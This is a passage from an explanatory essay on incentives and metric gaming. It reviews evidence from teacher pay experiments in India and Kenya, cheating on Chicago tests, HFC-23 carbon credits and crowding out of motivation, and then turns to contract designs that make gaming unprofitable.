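A regulator who rewards teachers for attendance has to hope that they will also teach. Test scores are closer to the goal, but rewarding them leaves room for the kind of coaching that took place in Texarkana.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government primary schools, drawn at random from a representative sample of districts in the rural parts of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' progress in maths and language. In another 100, all the teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average scores beyond the first five. A teacher whose pupils improved by 12 points would get 3,500 rupees, when a typical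 salary was about 8,000 rupees a month. The average bonus was around 3% of annual salary.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than those in schools without bonuses. Individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 on average and group bonuses by 0.15, although the two had done equally well in the first year. Another 200 schools in the study received either an extra teacher or a grant for materials. Those schools improved less than half as much, at a higher cost.

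The gains were not significantly larger on questions that had appeared before, as they should have been if teachers had simply drilled pupils on old tests. Pupils improved on both multiple-choice and written-answer questions, and on both textbook exercises and questions that tested the same skill in an unfamiliar form. Pupils in the bonus schools were no more likely to miss the final tests, so there is no sign that teachers kept weak pupils away. The researchers found two cases of cheating, both in the second year, and excluded them from the results.

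The best evidence of real learning comes from science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. Pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, though teachers do not seem to have taught these subjects differently. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman allowed for pupils' progress in maths and language, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to scores in these two subjects. The gains probably arose because pupils who read better also do better in other subjects.

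A similar idea had worked less well in Kenya. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools. A Dutch charity offered teachers at 50 of them, again chosen at random, prizes such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. Schools won prizes for a high average score in the district exams or for improving on their earlier results. To stop schools from pushing out weak pupils, the charity gave a very low mark to any enrolled pupil who did not sit the exam.

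By the second year, the score that determined the prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools. About two-thirds of this increase came from getting more pupils to sit the exam, and the rest from better marks. A pupil who stayed away counted as about 13 marks out of 100, averaged across subjects, while one who sat the exam scored 38 on average. Each extra pupil who sat it therefore added about 25 marks to the school's total. The share of pupils sitting the exam rose by seven percentage points. To achieve the same gain by teaching, the schools would have had to raise the mark of every pupil who sat the exam by about three points, but they raised marks by only about 1.7.

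The low mark for missing pupils was meant to reduce dropout, but the dropout rate stayed the same. Teachers were absent about as often as in the comparison schools, around a fifth of the time, and set no more homework, but they ran more exam preparation sessions. Three-quarters of them told interviewers they had increased homework, while their pupils reported no difference.

Pupils also took a separate test that had no effect on the prizes. In the second year, when this test consisted mainly of written-answer questions instead of multiple choice, the estimated gain was almost exactly zero. The estimate is imprecise and compatible with a true gain of up to about 0.1 standard deviations. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on this test and on the prize-linked exam do not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that teachers responded to the formula, but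 only moderate evidence that pupils learned no more than they would have without the prizes.

In the year after the prizes ended, the prize schools no longer had a significant advantage on the formula or in the exams. Glewwe and colleagues take this as a sign that teachers had aimed at short-term scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman reply that the effects of almost all educational programmes seem to fade when the programmes stop, so the original gains could still have reflected real learning.

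The two experiments had more similar effects on the rewarded exams than their reputations suggest. Group bonuses in Andhra Pradesh raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations over two years, and group prizes in Kenya raised them by 0.14. The experiments differed in their results on unrewarded tests. Muralidharan and Sundararaman had expected incentives to do little harm in India because many teachers there were making so little effort to begin with, and because preparing for exams there is similar to ordinary good teaching. Teacher absence was also high in Kenya, so low initial effort cannot fully explain the difference.

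### Changing the answers

Chicago's incentives for schools were closer to threats than bonuses. From 1996, the city's school system put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could dismiss or reassign the entire staff if the school failed to improve. It also started holding back pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades who scored below a minimum.

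In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched for teachers or administrators who had tampered with the tests. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to eight gave on the city's main test between 1993 and 2000, and they looked for classes with two suspicious features. One was a large rise in scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, when the pupils had other teachers. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many weak pupils giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions. These features should be nearly unrelated in honest classrooms, so finding them together much more often than chance would predict is a sign of cheating. Jacob and Levitt estimate from this method that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

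To let them check, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms in 2002, a few weeks after the annual test, under conditions that prevented staff from cheating. The table gives the average improvement since the previous year's test, as measured first by the annual test and then by the retest.

| Classrooms | Reading, ordinary test | Reading, retest | Maths, ordinary test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
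| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers but no unusually large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average classroom in the city had gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths. Classrooms suspected of cheating lost most of their extra gain on the retest, while classrooms with large gains but no suspected cheating kept nearly all of theirs. In the classrooms in the second row, staff had apparently cheated to make poor results look ordinary. The method therefore distinguishes cheating from good teaching well, at least in extreme cases.

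Cheating rose after the new policies in classes with low-scoring pupils. Under the strictest definition, Jacob and Levitt flagged an average of 1.1% of classes in any one subject. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the end of automatic promotion raised it by about 0.65. Classes with high-scoring pupils, where the policies posed little threat, showed no significant change. These effects are large given that the city did not carry out its threat to dismiss staff at any elementary school on probation during the period.

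The cheating does not show that the policy failed overall. Some staff cheated before 1996, when little depended on the scores, and more than 95% of classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating. Jacob and Levitt measured how much staff cheated, not whether pupils learned more or less on balance, but they cite several earlier studies in which such policies appeared to raise achievement.

### Making gas in order to destroy it

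Chemical factories provide the clearest modern counterpart to breeding rabbits for a bounty. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant, and tonne for tonne it warms the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a factory that destroyed HFC-23 could earn carbon credits and sell them to buyers, who counted them toward their own obligations to cut emissions. The credits were meant to reduce greenhouse gas in the air, but factories earned them according to how much gas they destroyed. A factory that made extra gas and then destroyed it earned credits without reducing anything, and the buyers of those credits could go on emitting.

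*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, under one of the protocol's schemes. All of them increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying it. The increase took place between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss is reported as saying that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing. The study has no comparison group, and a factory can also produce more waste gas because it is selling more of its main product. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason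 for every project to reach record levels of waste gas just when it could earn credits for destroying it.

The Clean Development Mechanism, a sister scheme for projects in developing countries, was much larger. It issued more than 540 million credits, about a third of its total, to 19 projects that destroyed HFC-23. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destroying the gas at less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the credit for each tonne sold for more than €24 at its peak in 2008. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits for it. This comparison is more informative than the Russian one because it includes periods without the incentive.

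The overall damage is less certain. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by the research institute RFF found that some factories had raised production between 2001 and 2004, the years used to set their baselines, and later received too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. Even if they did, some factories changed what they produced to earn credits, and the scheme paid many times what the destruction cost.

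### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the cases. The last column gives any available evidence about the goal from sources other than the rewarded metric.

| Case | What earned the reward | Easiest way to game it | Effect on the metric | Separate evidence about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safelite | Windows installed | Rushing | 20% more per worker | No defect figures |
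| Rajasthan | Days with two valid photographs | Leaving between photographs | Most days earned credit honestly | Absence halved, and test scores up 0.17 |
| Andhra Pradesh | Gains in maths and language | Drilling for the test | Up 0.22 on average | Science up 0.11, social studies up 0.18 |
| Kenya | School's average exam mark | Coaching, and filling the exam room | Up 0.22 | No clear gain on a separate test |
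| Chicago | Reaching minimum scores | Altering answers | Large gains in suspected classes | Most of the extra gain vanished on a retest |
| Russian factories | Waste gas destroyed | Making more gas | Record levels | None |

Incentives can work when the metric covers most of the job, as at Safelite, where installing windows is nearly all that an installer does. A narrower metric can also be good enough if raising it tends to raise what it leaves out. The camera scheme paid only for attendance, which is a small part of teaching, but it worked because the rest of the job followed from attendance. A teacher who has walked to the school and is facing a room of children finds it fairly easy to teach them, and teachers in the camera schools told the researchers that they spent little time preparing lessons. In Andhra Pradesh, better reading helped pupils in subjects that earned no bonus.

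How much money or effort gaming takes seems to matter more. Safelite's installers paid for their own bad work, and a teacher in Rajasthan who wanted to cheat the camera still had to be at the school with eight children at the start and end of the day, which was most of the effort of attending. But a Russian factory could produce another tonne of waste gas and destroy it for much less than the credits were worth.

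Chicago is a better test than a comparison between countries, because teachers in the same city faced the same exam under different conditions. The rate of suspected cheating was 0.8 percentage points lower in classes that mixed two grades, where a teacher who cheated would have had to deal with two different exams at once. It was also lower where more of the pupils had scores that did not count in the official results, so that altering them would help the school less, and about 0.7 points higher where teachers gave the exam to their own pupils. These differences are big compared with the average rate of 1.1%. But the city did not assign teachers to these conditions at random, so other differences between the classes may explain some of the gap.

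The last comparison suggests that it matters who records the data. In Andhra Pradesh, outside teams of five gave the tests, checked each pupil's identity, and had the papers marked at a central location the same day. Independent recording prevents lies about the metric, but people can still raise it truthfully in useless ways. The Kenyan pupils really did sit the exam, and the Russian factories could have reported every tonne accurately and still collected credits for gas they had no other reason to make.

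Holmström is more pessimistic about incentives in companies. With the phony accounts at Wells Fargo in mind, he writes that strong financial incentives inside firms "can be very dysfunctional" and are typically best avoided. Safelite is an exception. Its installers worked individually, customers soon discovered bad work, and the company could trace it. By contrast, a bank customer may not notice an unwanted account for months. Lazear himself thought piece rates suited Safelite especially well and might suit managerial and professional jobs less.

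Six cases cannot show how much each of these conditions contributes, because the cases also differ in many other ways. The Kenya and Andhra Pradesh cases, for example, differ in the size and form of the reward and the type of exam.

### What the well-known cases cannot show

The cases that people remember are not a fair sample. A factory that makes a greenhouse gas in order to be paid for destroying it is more memorable than one that cuts its emissions because they cost money. Schemes that change nothing are the least memorable, and may be common. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two randomised trials of performance pay for teachers, in New York and Tennessee, that had no effect on learning.

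Those two are on a short list of what they considered the best studies of paying teachers by test results. The list also includes the Kenyan experiment and two studies of high schools in Israel, which found improvements. With Andhra Pradesh included, three studies found clear gains, one found narrow gains and two found no gains. None of the six found that pupils learned less because of the reward. These results are the closest the evidence above comes to a rate, but they cover only one occupation, the list dates from 2011, and the researchers chose the studies for their own paper instead of searching systematically.

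Successful schemes are also unrepresentative, because companies choose how to pay people, and those that adopt piece rates are likely to be the ones where output is easy to count. Lazear makes this point himself, arguing that his results show that the method of payment matters, not that every company should copy Safelite. A company whose scheme ended badly may also be less willing to give a researcher its records. The experiment in Andhra Pradesh is more representative because the researchers picked the schools at random, so its results apply to government primary schools across the rural part of the state.

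Undetected gaming biases the evidence in the other direction by making a failed scheme look like a success. The size of this bias depends on how hard the researchers looked for gaming. In Rajasthan they made surprise visits, and in Andhra Pradesh they compared different kinds of questions and tested school subjects that carried no reward. At Safelite, the reason to think quality did not suffer comes from a description of the company's rules.

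Jacob and Levitt tested their method for detecting teacher cheating by altering pupils' answers in the data and counting how often they detected the changes. They did so less than 60% of the time when they corrected six answers for half of a class, and 4% of the time when they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class. Because they missed so many of these changes and rarely accused an honest teacher, their estimate that cheating occurs in 4% to 5% of classrooms is almost certainly too low. It also leaves out subtler methods, such as giving pupils extra time.

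## Does a reward add to what the agent already wants?

The plus sign in the formula G_AR = G_A0 + M_R implies that a resident who already traps a few rabbits to help the neighbours will trap more for a bounty. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this assumption *separability*. Under separability, a reward has the same effect however much the agent already cares, and it doesn't change how much the agent cares. A reward *crowds out* the agent's own reasons for acting well if it weakens them, and crowds them in if it strengthens them. A reward that crowds out some goodwill can still do some good, because the agent does less than before only if the reward removes more motivation than it adds.

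### Fining parents who came late

The best-known evidence against separability comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late, but the contract set no penalty for lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late pick-ups for 20 weeks (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, and they dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four never had a fine.

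| Weeks | Late pick-ups per week, centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (no fine yet) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (fine) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (fine removed) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups had not yet risen in the first week of the fine, when the six centres averaged 6.5. The number then climbed for about a month and settled at more than twice its original level, where it stayed after the fine ended.

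The fine was small compared with a parking fine, which was 75 shekels. Parents rarely came after half past four, so they were paying roughly what half an hour of babysitting would have cost, at 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expected a large enough one to reduce lateness.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, he found that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, then repeated the experiment at ten centres with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, such as having the managers agree to take his calls. Lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine, and this time it rose significantly further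 after the fine ended. The same researchers ran both studies, so an independent field replication would be stronger evidence.

Other researchers described an imaginary day-care centre to people online, who said they would be late less often when the centre charged a fine. This is only weak evidence against the field results, because the respondents had no child to collect.

### What a reward tells the agent

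Gneezy and Rustichini offer one explanation in which parents are entirely selfish. Before the fine, parents did not know how the owner would respond to repeated lateness, and a strict owner might have expelled the child, so they kept their lateness low enough that no owner would bother to act. Parents took the fine as a sign that the owner was lenient and that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They tested this over a few weeks, found it was true, and kept believing it after the fine ended.

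On this account, the parents' goal never changed. The fine added a small, certain penalty for being late and removed a larger, vaguer one. The fine still added to the parents' existing motives, but the regulator failed to account for the penalty it removed.

In 2003, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled a related case in which the regulator knows something about the task or the agent that the agent does not. The agent may take a large bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant, or that the regulator doubts the agent's ability. The agent may work harder while the bonus lasts but be less willing to do the task afterwards.

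People may take an offer of payment for vaccination as a sign that the vaccine is unsafe. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven would have accepted a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined it when asked to consider a payment. Raising the idea of payment also lowered the vaccine's perceived safety by nine percentage points.

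An incentive can also reveal what the regulator thinks of the agent. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit, beyond which it would dock pay. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days the following year, up from 6,432, and suggest that many were angry about the new system. The department had also cancelled their holiday bonuses, so the sick-leave limit was not their only grievance.

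### Norms and appearances

Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation is that a price changes the norm parents follow. When a teacher stays late for nothing, parents see a favour they should not abuse, but when there is a price, they see a service they may buy as much of as they like. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high when the price went back to zero. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini add a further norm, that something once sold as a commodity remains one. They acknowledge that they need three norms to explain three facts, and that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

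The second study recorded each family separately and found that lateness increased most in families that had already been late most often. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, people who care most have the most motivation to lose, so punctual families might have been expected to change most. The pattern fits the selfish explanation slightly better, although the often-late families probably also had the most to gain from coming late.

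The framing of a payment can matter even when the amount is the same. In an experiment in *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), participants could take money from another person. Charging them a fee beforehand significantly reduced the total taken, while an equal fine afterwards had no significant overall effect. If people always treated a fine as a price, the fee and the fine should have had the same effect.

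A reward can also make a good act look less generous. Someone who gives blood for nothing appears generous, but someone who gives it for a voucher may just want the voucher, and perhaps even the donor can't be sure. *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2025) argues that this should matter less for acts that already have a selfish motive. People get vaccinated partly to protect themselves, so vaccination isn't clear evidence of generosity even when it is unpaid, and payment does little to change how generous it looks. The paper's experiment found no crowding out, as predicted. This does not contradict the result for vaccine-hesitant adults, since a payment can make a vaccine seem less safe whether or not anyone cares about looking generous.

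Bowles and Polanía-Reyes add that a reward can conflict with the agent's desire for autonomy. In one experiment they describe, children under two readily helped an adult retrieve an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40% after they had received a toy for it. The toy gave the children little reason to think badly of the adult, so Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the reward turned helping from something the children chose to do into compliance.

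### When a weak reward does worse than none

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish *categorical* crowding out, which depends only on whether there is a reward, from *marginal* crowding out, which depends on its size. In a slightly simplified version of their model, an agent keeps working until the cost of one more unit equals:

s + λ0(1 + λc + λm s)

Here s is the reward per unit, and λ0 is the value the agent puts on each unit for unselfish reasons when there is no reward. The categorical effect, λc, applies only when s is not zero, and λm is the marginal effect. Both effects are negative if the reward crowds out the agent's motives, and zero under separability.

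Suppose a resident values each trapped rabbit at £3 because trapping it helps the neighbours. Trapping the first rabbit in a month is 10p worth of trouble, and each further rabbit is 10p more trouble than the last. Without a bounty, the resident traps 30.

| Bounty per rabbit | Rabbits trapped if the reward simply adds | If any bounty halves the unselfish motive | If each £1 of bounty takes 60p off the motive |
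|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| £0.50 | 35 | 20 | 32 |
| £1.50 | 45 | 30 | 36 |
| £4.00 | 70 | 55 | 46 |

If a bounty of any size halves the resident's motive (λc = −0.5), it removes the equivalent of £1.50 per rabbit. With a bounty of 50p, the resident therefore traps ten fewer rabbits than with no bounty, and only a bounty above £1.50 increases the catch. At £4, the resident traps 25 more rabbits than with no bounty, but the council pays for all 55, so each extra rabbit costs it £8.80. If the bounty had simply added to the motive, each extra rabbit would have cost £7.

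If the loss of motivation depends only on the size of the bounty (λm = −0.2), even a small bounty helps a little. Raising the bounty would make things worse only if each extra pound removed more than a pound's worth of motivation, and only until no motivation was left.

Several experiments have found the dip at low rewards. In *Pay Enough-Or Don't Pay At All* (1998), Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them a further 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group offered 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including the one offered nothing extra. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that when they offered money, offering more always improved performance, but that a small payment could be worse than none.

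In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024) revisited another of Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments, in which students collected donations for charity. They used a larger sample of 245 pairs of students. Pairs who could keep the equivalent of 1% of what they raised collected less than pairs offered nothing. The students knew that the researchers, not the charities, were paying, so they were not holding back to save the charities money. Pairs who received public recognition and heard more about the importance of the task collected more than any other group, including pairs offered 10%.

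The evidence from imagined situations is less clear. In a 2004 experiment by Heyman and Ariely, people said they would be less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate one. *Effort for Payment*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which had more than 3,300 participants and mixed results.

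In a public goods experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, a reward displaced goodwill without reducing total contributions. 192 German students chose how much to contribute to a common project. Purely selfish students would have contributed 25 units without a bonus, and 50 when the highest contributor received a large one. The actual averages were 37 and 53, so goodwill added 12 units without the bonus and only 3 with it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the presence of a bonus eliminated 21% of the goodwill and that each further unit of bonus had 26% less effect than it should have. However, they drew these figures from a straight line through two averages, and contributions with a small bonus did not differ significantly from those with none.

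The presence of an incentive can also strengthen, or "crowd in", the motives an agent already has. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment in which Colombian villagers shared an imaginary natural resource. The villagers took 44% less than selfish players would have, and 55% less when there was a small fine for taking too much.

### Paying people to give blood

In 1971 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that payment would undermine voluntary blood donation. Few economists believed him at the time, but health authorities adopted guidelines against paying donors. According to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute, those guidelines rest partly on uncontrolled studies and on surveys about hypothetical situations.

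In 2013, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim published a review in *Science* of rewards offered for real blood donations. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* reports that 18 of the 19 rewards, from gift cards to a day off work, increased donations, while a free cholesterol test did not. More valuable rewards had larger effects, and for the 15 rewards with data on safety, there was no sign that the blood became less safe. Macis concludes that these studies "clearly refute" the earlier findings.

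Rewards do not generally reduce blood donations, but they may raise the total supply of blood by less than they raise donations at the rewarded drive. *Will There Be Blood?* (2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that rewards drew many donors away from neighbouring drives that offered none. Incentives may shift good deeds from one place or cause to another in this way, and IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* describes such shifts as, in many contexts, a more serious problem than crowding out.

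*Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011) reports an experiment with nearly 100,000 people that allowed for such shifts. Rewards also led people to change the timing of their donations, so donations dipped just after the offer ended, but the overall effect was still positive. One group did show signs of crowding out, as people who received a reward by surprise were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received none.

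Small rewards for giving blood seem to have no effect more often than they reduce donations. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Argentina in which only the more valuable rewards increased donations. The blood studies are therefore compatible with some crowding out at low rewards, although none shows a fall like the one in the charity experiment.

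### How common is crowding out?

The evidence that crowding out is common comes mainly from laboratory experiments. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies and found that people rewarded for taking part in an activity were less likely to continue it by choice. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 34th percentile. Rewards for good performance had a smaller effect, of 0.28, and praise made people more likely to continue. These figures measure what people did when free to choose, so they don't show that people work less while a reward is on offer.

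Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found that crowding effects were common in the 50 economic experiments they surveyed, with crowding out more frequent than crowding in. But they point out that these experiments involved sharing or cooperation, where people had unselfish motives that a reward could displace. They don't estimate how common crowding effects are in ordinary economic life, and say that the experiments offer little evidence about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

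Newer evidence from people who manage natural resources is more favourable to incentives. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other resource users made 44,540 decisions about conservation. On average, payments increased conservation, and people conserved no less after the payments ended than they would have without them. But the experiments were games, and Vorlaufer and colleagues question how far the results apply elsewhere. Evidence from paid work also varies. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites a study in which pay did not undermine the motivation of programmers who contributed to Apache software.

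A reward may also change which motives matter without reducing output. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis of 40 years of research, found that people's interest in a task predicted their performance less strongly when rewards depended directly on performance. Incentives predicted how much people did better than interest did, but interest was the better predictor of quality. These are correlations, but they suggest a danger in jobs like teaching, where the regulator can reward quantity but must rely on the agent's own motives for quality.

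Crowding out is therefore real, but the day-care result is a poor guide to what a typical reward will do. A reward seems most likely to reduce the desired behaviour when it is small and people were already acting out of goodwill or obligation. When people have little goodwill to lose, even a prominent reward may be safe. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports three experiments and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 alumni. Drawing attention to an incentive worked better on people with low motivation to help than on those with high motivation.

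### Mistaking the metric for the goal

A reward can also change what the agent believes the goal to be. Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. For example, a bank manager may be responsible for building lasting relationships with customers but receive a bonus based on accounts per customer. The manager may come to think that having more accounts is the same as having a better relationship with the bank. Surrogation differs from gaming the metric, in which the manager knows the two are different and exploits the difference.

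In laboratory experiments published in 2012 and 2013, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself. Participants acted as managers carrying out a company's strategy. Those paid on a single measure were more likely to surrogate than those paid on several, and those who had helped choose the strategy were less likely to do so. Short laboratory tasks can show that pay contributes to surrogation, but not how long it lasts in a real job.

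Surrogation changes G_A0. Suppose a teacher cares about pupils' learning and also receives a bonus for their test scores. As long as the teacher knows that scores and learning differ, concern for learning limits how much time the teacher spends on test practice. If the teacher comes to believe that higher scores are the same as more learning, that concern becomes another reason to practise for the test.

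Surrogation is hard to tell from gaming while the reward is in place. The contractors in Texarkana may have believed that higher scores were the goal, or they may have used this as an excuse. Ending the reward would help to tell the two apart, as with the rabbit bounty, because only a teacher who has come to see the scores as the goal would still have a reason to drill pupils for the test.

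## Can a reward be designed so that gaming does not pay?

A weaker reward reduces gaming, but it also reduces useful work. Economists and computer scientists have proposed remedies that let the regulator keep a strong reward. Some change how pay depends on the metric, while others change who checks the numbers or who gets the job. Each blocks some kinds of gaming but not others.

### Pay on a straight line

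Suppose the council promises its rabbit catcher £100 if the crops saved in a year are worth at least £1,000, and nothing otherwise. By summer the catcher is on course to save £500 of crops through ordinary work, too little to earn the bonus. An untested poison has an even chance of saving £1,000 of crops or none. Using it would raise the catcher's expected pay from nothing to £50, while the expected value of the crops saved would stay at £500.

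Barron and colleagues show that such gambles also weaken the incentive to work. They assume the agent can add any risk that leaves the average result unchanged. A catcher on course to save £300 can then take a gamble with a 30% chance of reaching the target, and one on course to save £700 can take a gamble with a 70% chance. Their expected bonuses are £30 and £70, the same as they would earn from a 10% share of the crops saved. The target therefore motivates them no more than the share does, and it gives them no reason to save more than £1,000. A catcher paid by the share also has nothing to gain from using the poison.

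The same thing happens wherever a good result adds more to pay than an equally bad one takes away. Gibbons cites studies of mutual funds, where a very good year attracts more money than a very bad year drives away. Supposedly conservative funds responded by taking more risk. Moving sales between months to hit a target is mathematically the same problem, with the share of months replacing the probability of winning.

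If gambling costs the agent something, the best pay scheme can curve upwards a little. Rare disasters are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the poison might also kill livestock, for a net loss of £9,000 that the catcher could never repay. With a £100 bonus for reaching £1,000, a catcher who does no work can now find a gamble with a 90% chance of success, worth £90 on average. A catcher on course to save £500 can find one with a 95% chance, worth £95, so saving £500 of crops raises expected pay by only £5.

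A 10% share would restore the incentive only if it also applied to losses. The catcher cannot pay anything back, so pay would have to be zero at the worst result and rise from there, and the council would owe £900 for a year in which the catcher saved nothing. Barron and colleagues show that as the possible disaster gets larger, the amount of effort worth paying for falls towards zero. They mention a suggestion that poor incentives led the insurer AIG to accept a small risk of enormous losses in exchange for earnings that looked stable.

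### Keep the weights uncertain

When pay depends on several metrics, an agent can also concentrate on whichever is easiest to raise. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell what the exam would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows when this kind of uncertainty helps.

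Suppose the council needs both traps and fences, because neither is much use without the other, and can measure the work done on each. Some catchers find trapping slightly easier and others find fencing easier, but only the catcher knows which. If the council pays the same for both, every catcher does only the easier one. Letting catchers choose from a menu of contracts does not solve this, because the contract meant for people who find trapping hard has to pay more for trapping, so people who find trapping easy will choose it.

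The council can instead announce that, once the work is done, it will toss a coin to decide which of the two tasks to pay for. A catcher who only sets traps may then earn nothing, while one who does about as much of each task earns about the same either way. A cautious catcher will therefore do both.

In the model, each unit of effort on the harder task counts as λ units of effort on the easier one. If the council pays β per unit for the task that the coin picks, the efforts on the easier task, e1, and the harder task, e2, satisfy:

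e1 + λe2 = β / (1 + λ)

e1 − e2 = ln(λ) / (rβ)

Here r is the catcher's dislike of risk. The table uses λ = 1.25 and β = 4.5.

| Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 2.04 | 0 |

In the last row the equations would require negative effort on the harder task, so the catcher drops it altogether.

The coin toss itself adds little risk for a cautious catcher, because balanced work hedges against it. But paying a high rate for one task exposes the catcher to more of the ordinary luck in that task. If luck on the two tasks is independent, compensating the catcher for it costs about two and a half times as much as under an open contract that pays for both tasks and requires the same effort.

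Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better if the regulator knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent is not cautious enough to do both, or if the regulator cares less about balance than the agent cares about which task it does. If the regulator cares enough about balance, the coin is better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when luck affects both tasks in much the same way. It is also better when luck has little effect and the agent is very cautious. These results compare only schemes in which pay rises in a straight line with measured performance once the coin has landed. In theory, a more complicated open contract could beat the coin, but it would be hard to explain to the agent.

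The magazine *U.S. News* published the exact weights behind its law school rankings. Some schools then cut their full-time student numbers to raise median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would reveal less about its methods. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that secret rules tend to leak because people can work them out by studying the decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. Choosing the weights by coin toss after the work is done avoids this problem because there is nothing to leak beforehand. But uncertainty about the weights does not discourage gaming that raises every possible version of the score, such as breeding rabbits when every version rewards people for dead ones.

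### Use judgement instead of a formula

The council may recognise a good year's work even if it cannot define one precisely enough for a court. It can then promise a discretionary bonus, but it can also break that promise. The catcher has reason to believe the promise only if the council would be worse off breaking it than keeping it.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed such promises in 1994, and Gibbons gives a short version of their model. Each year is either good or bad, both sides can see which, and the catcher's effort raises the chance of a good one. If the council withholds a bonus it owes, the catcher never trusts it again and the council loses everything it would have gained in later years. It therefore does better to pay as long as:

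b ≤ V(b) / r

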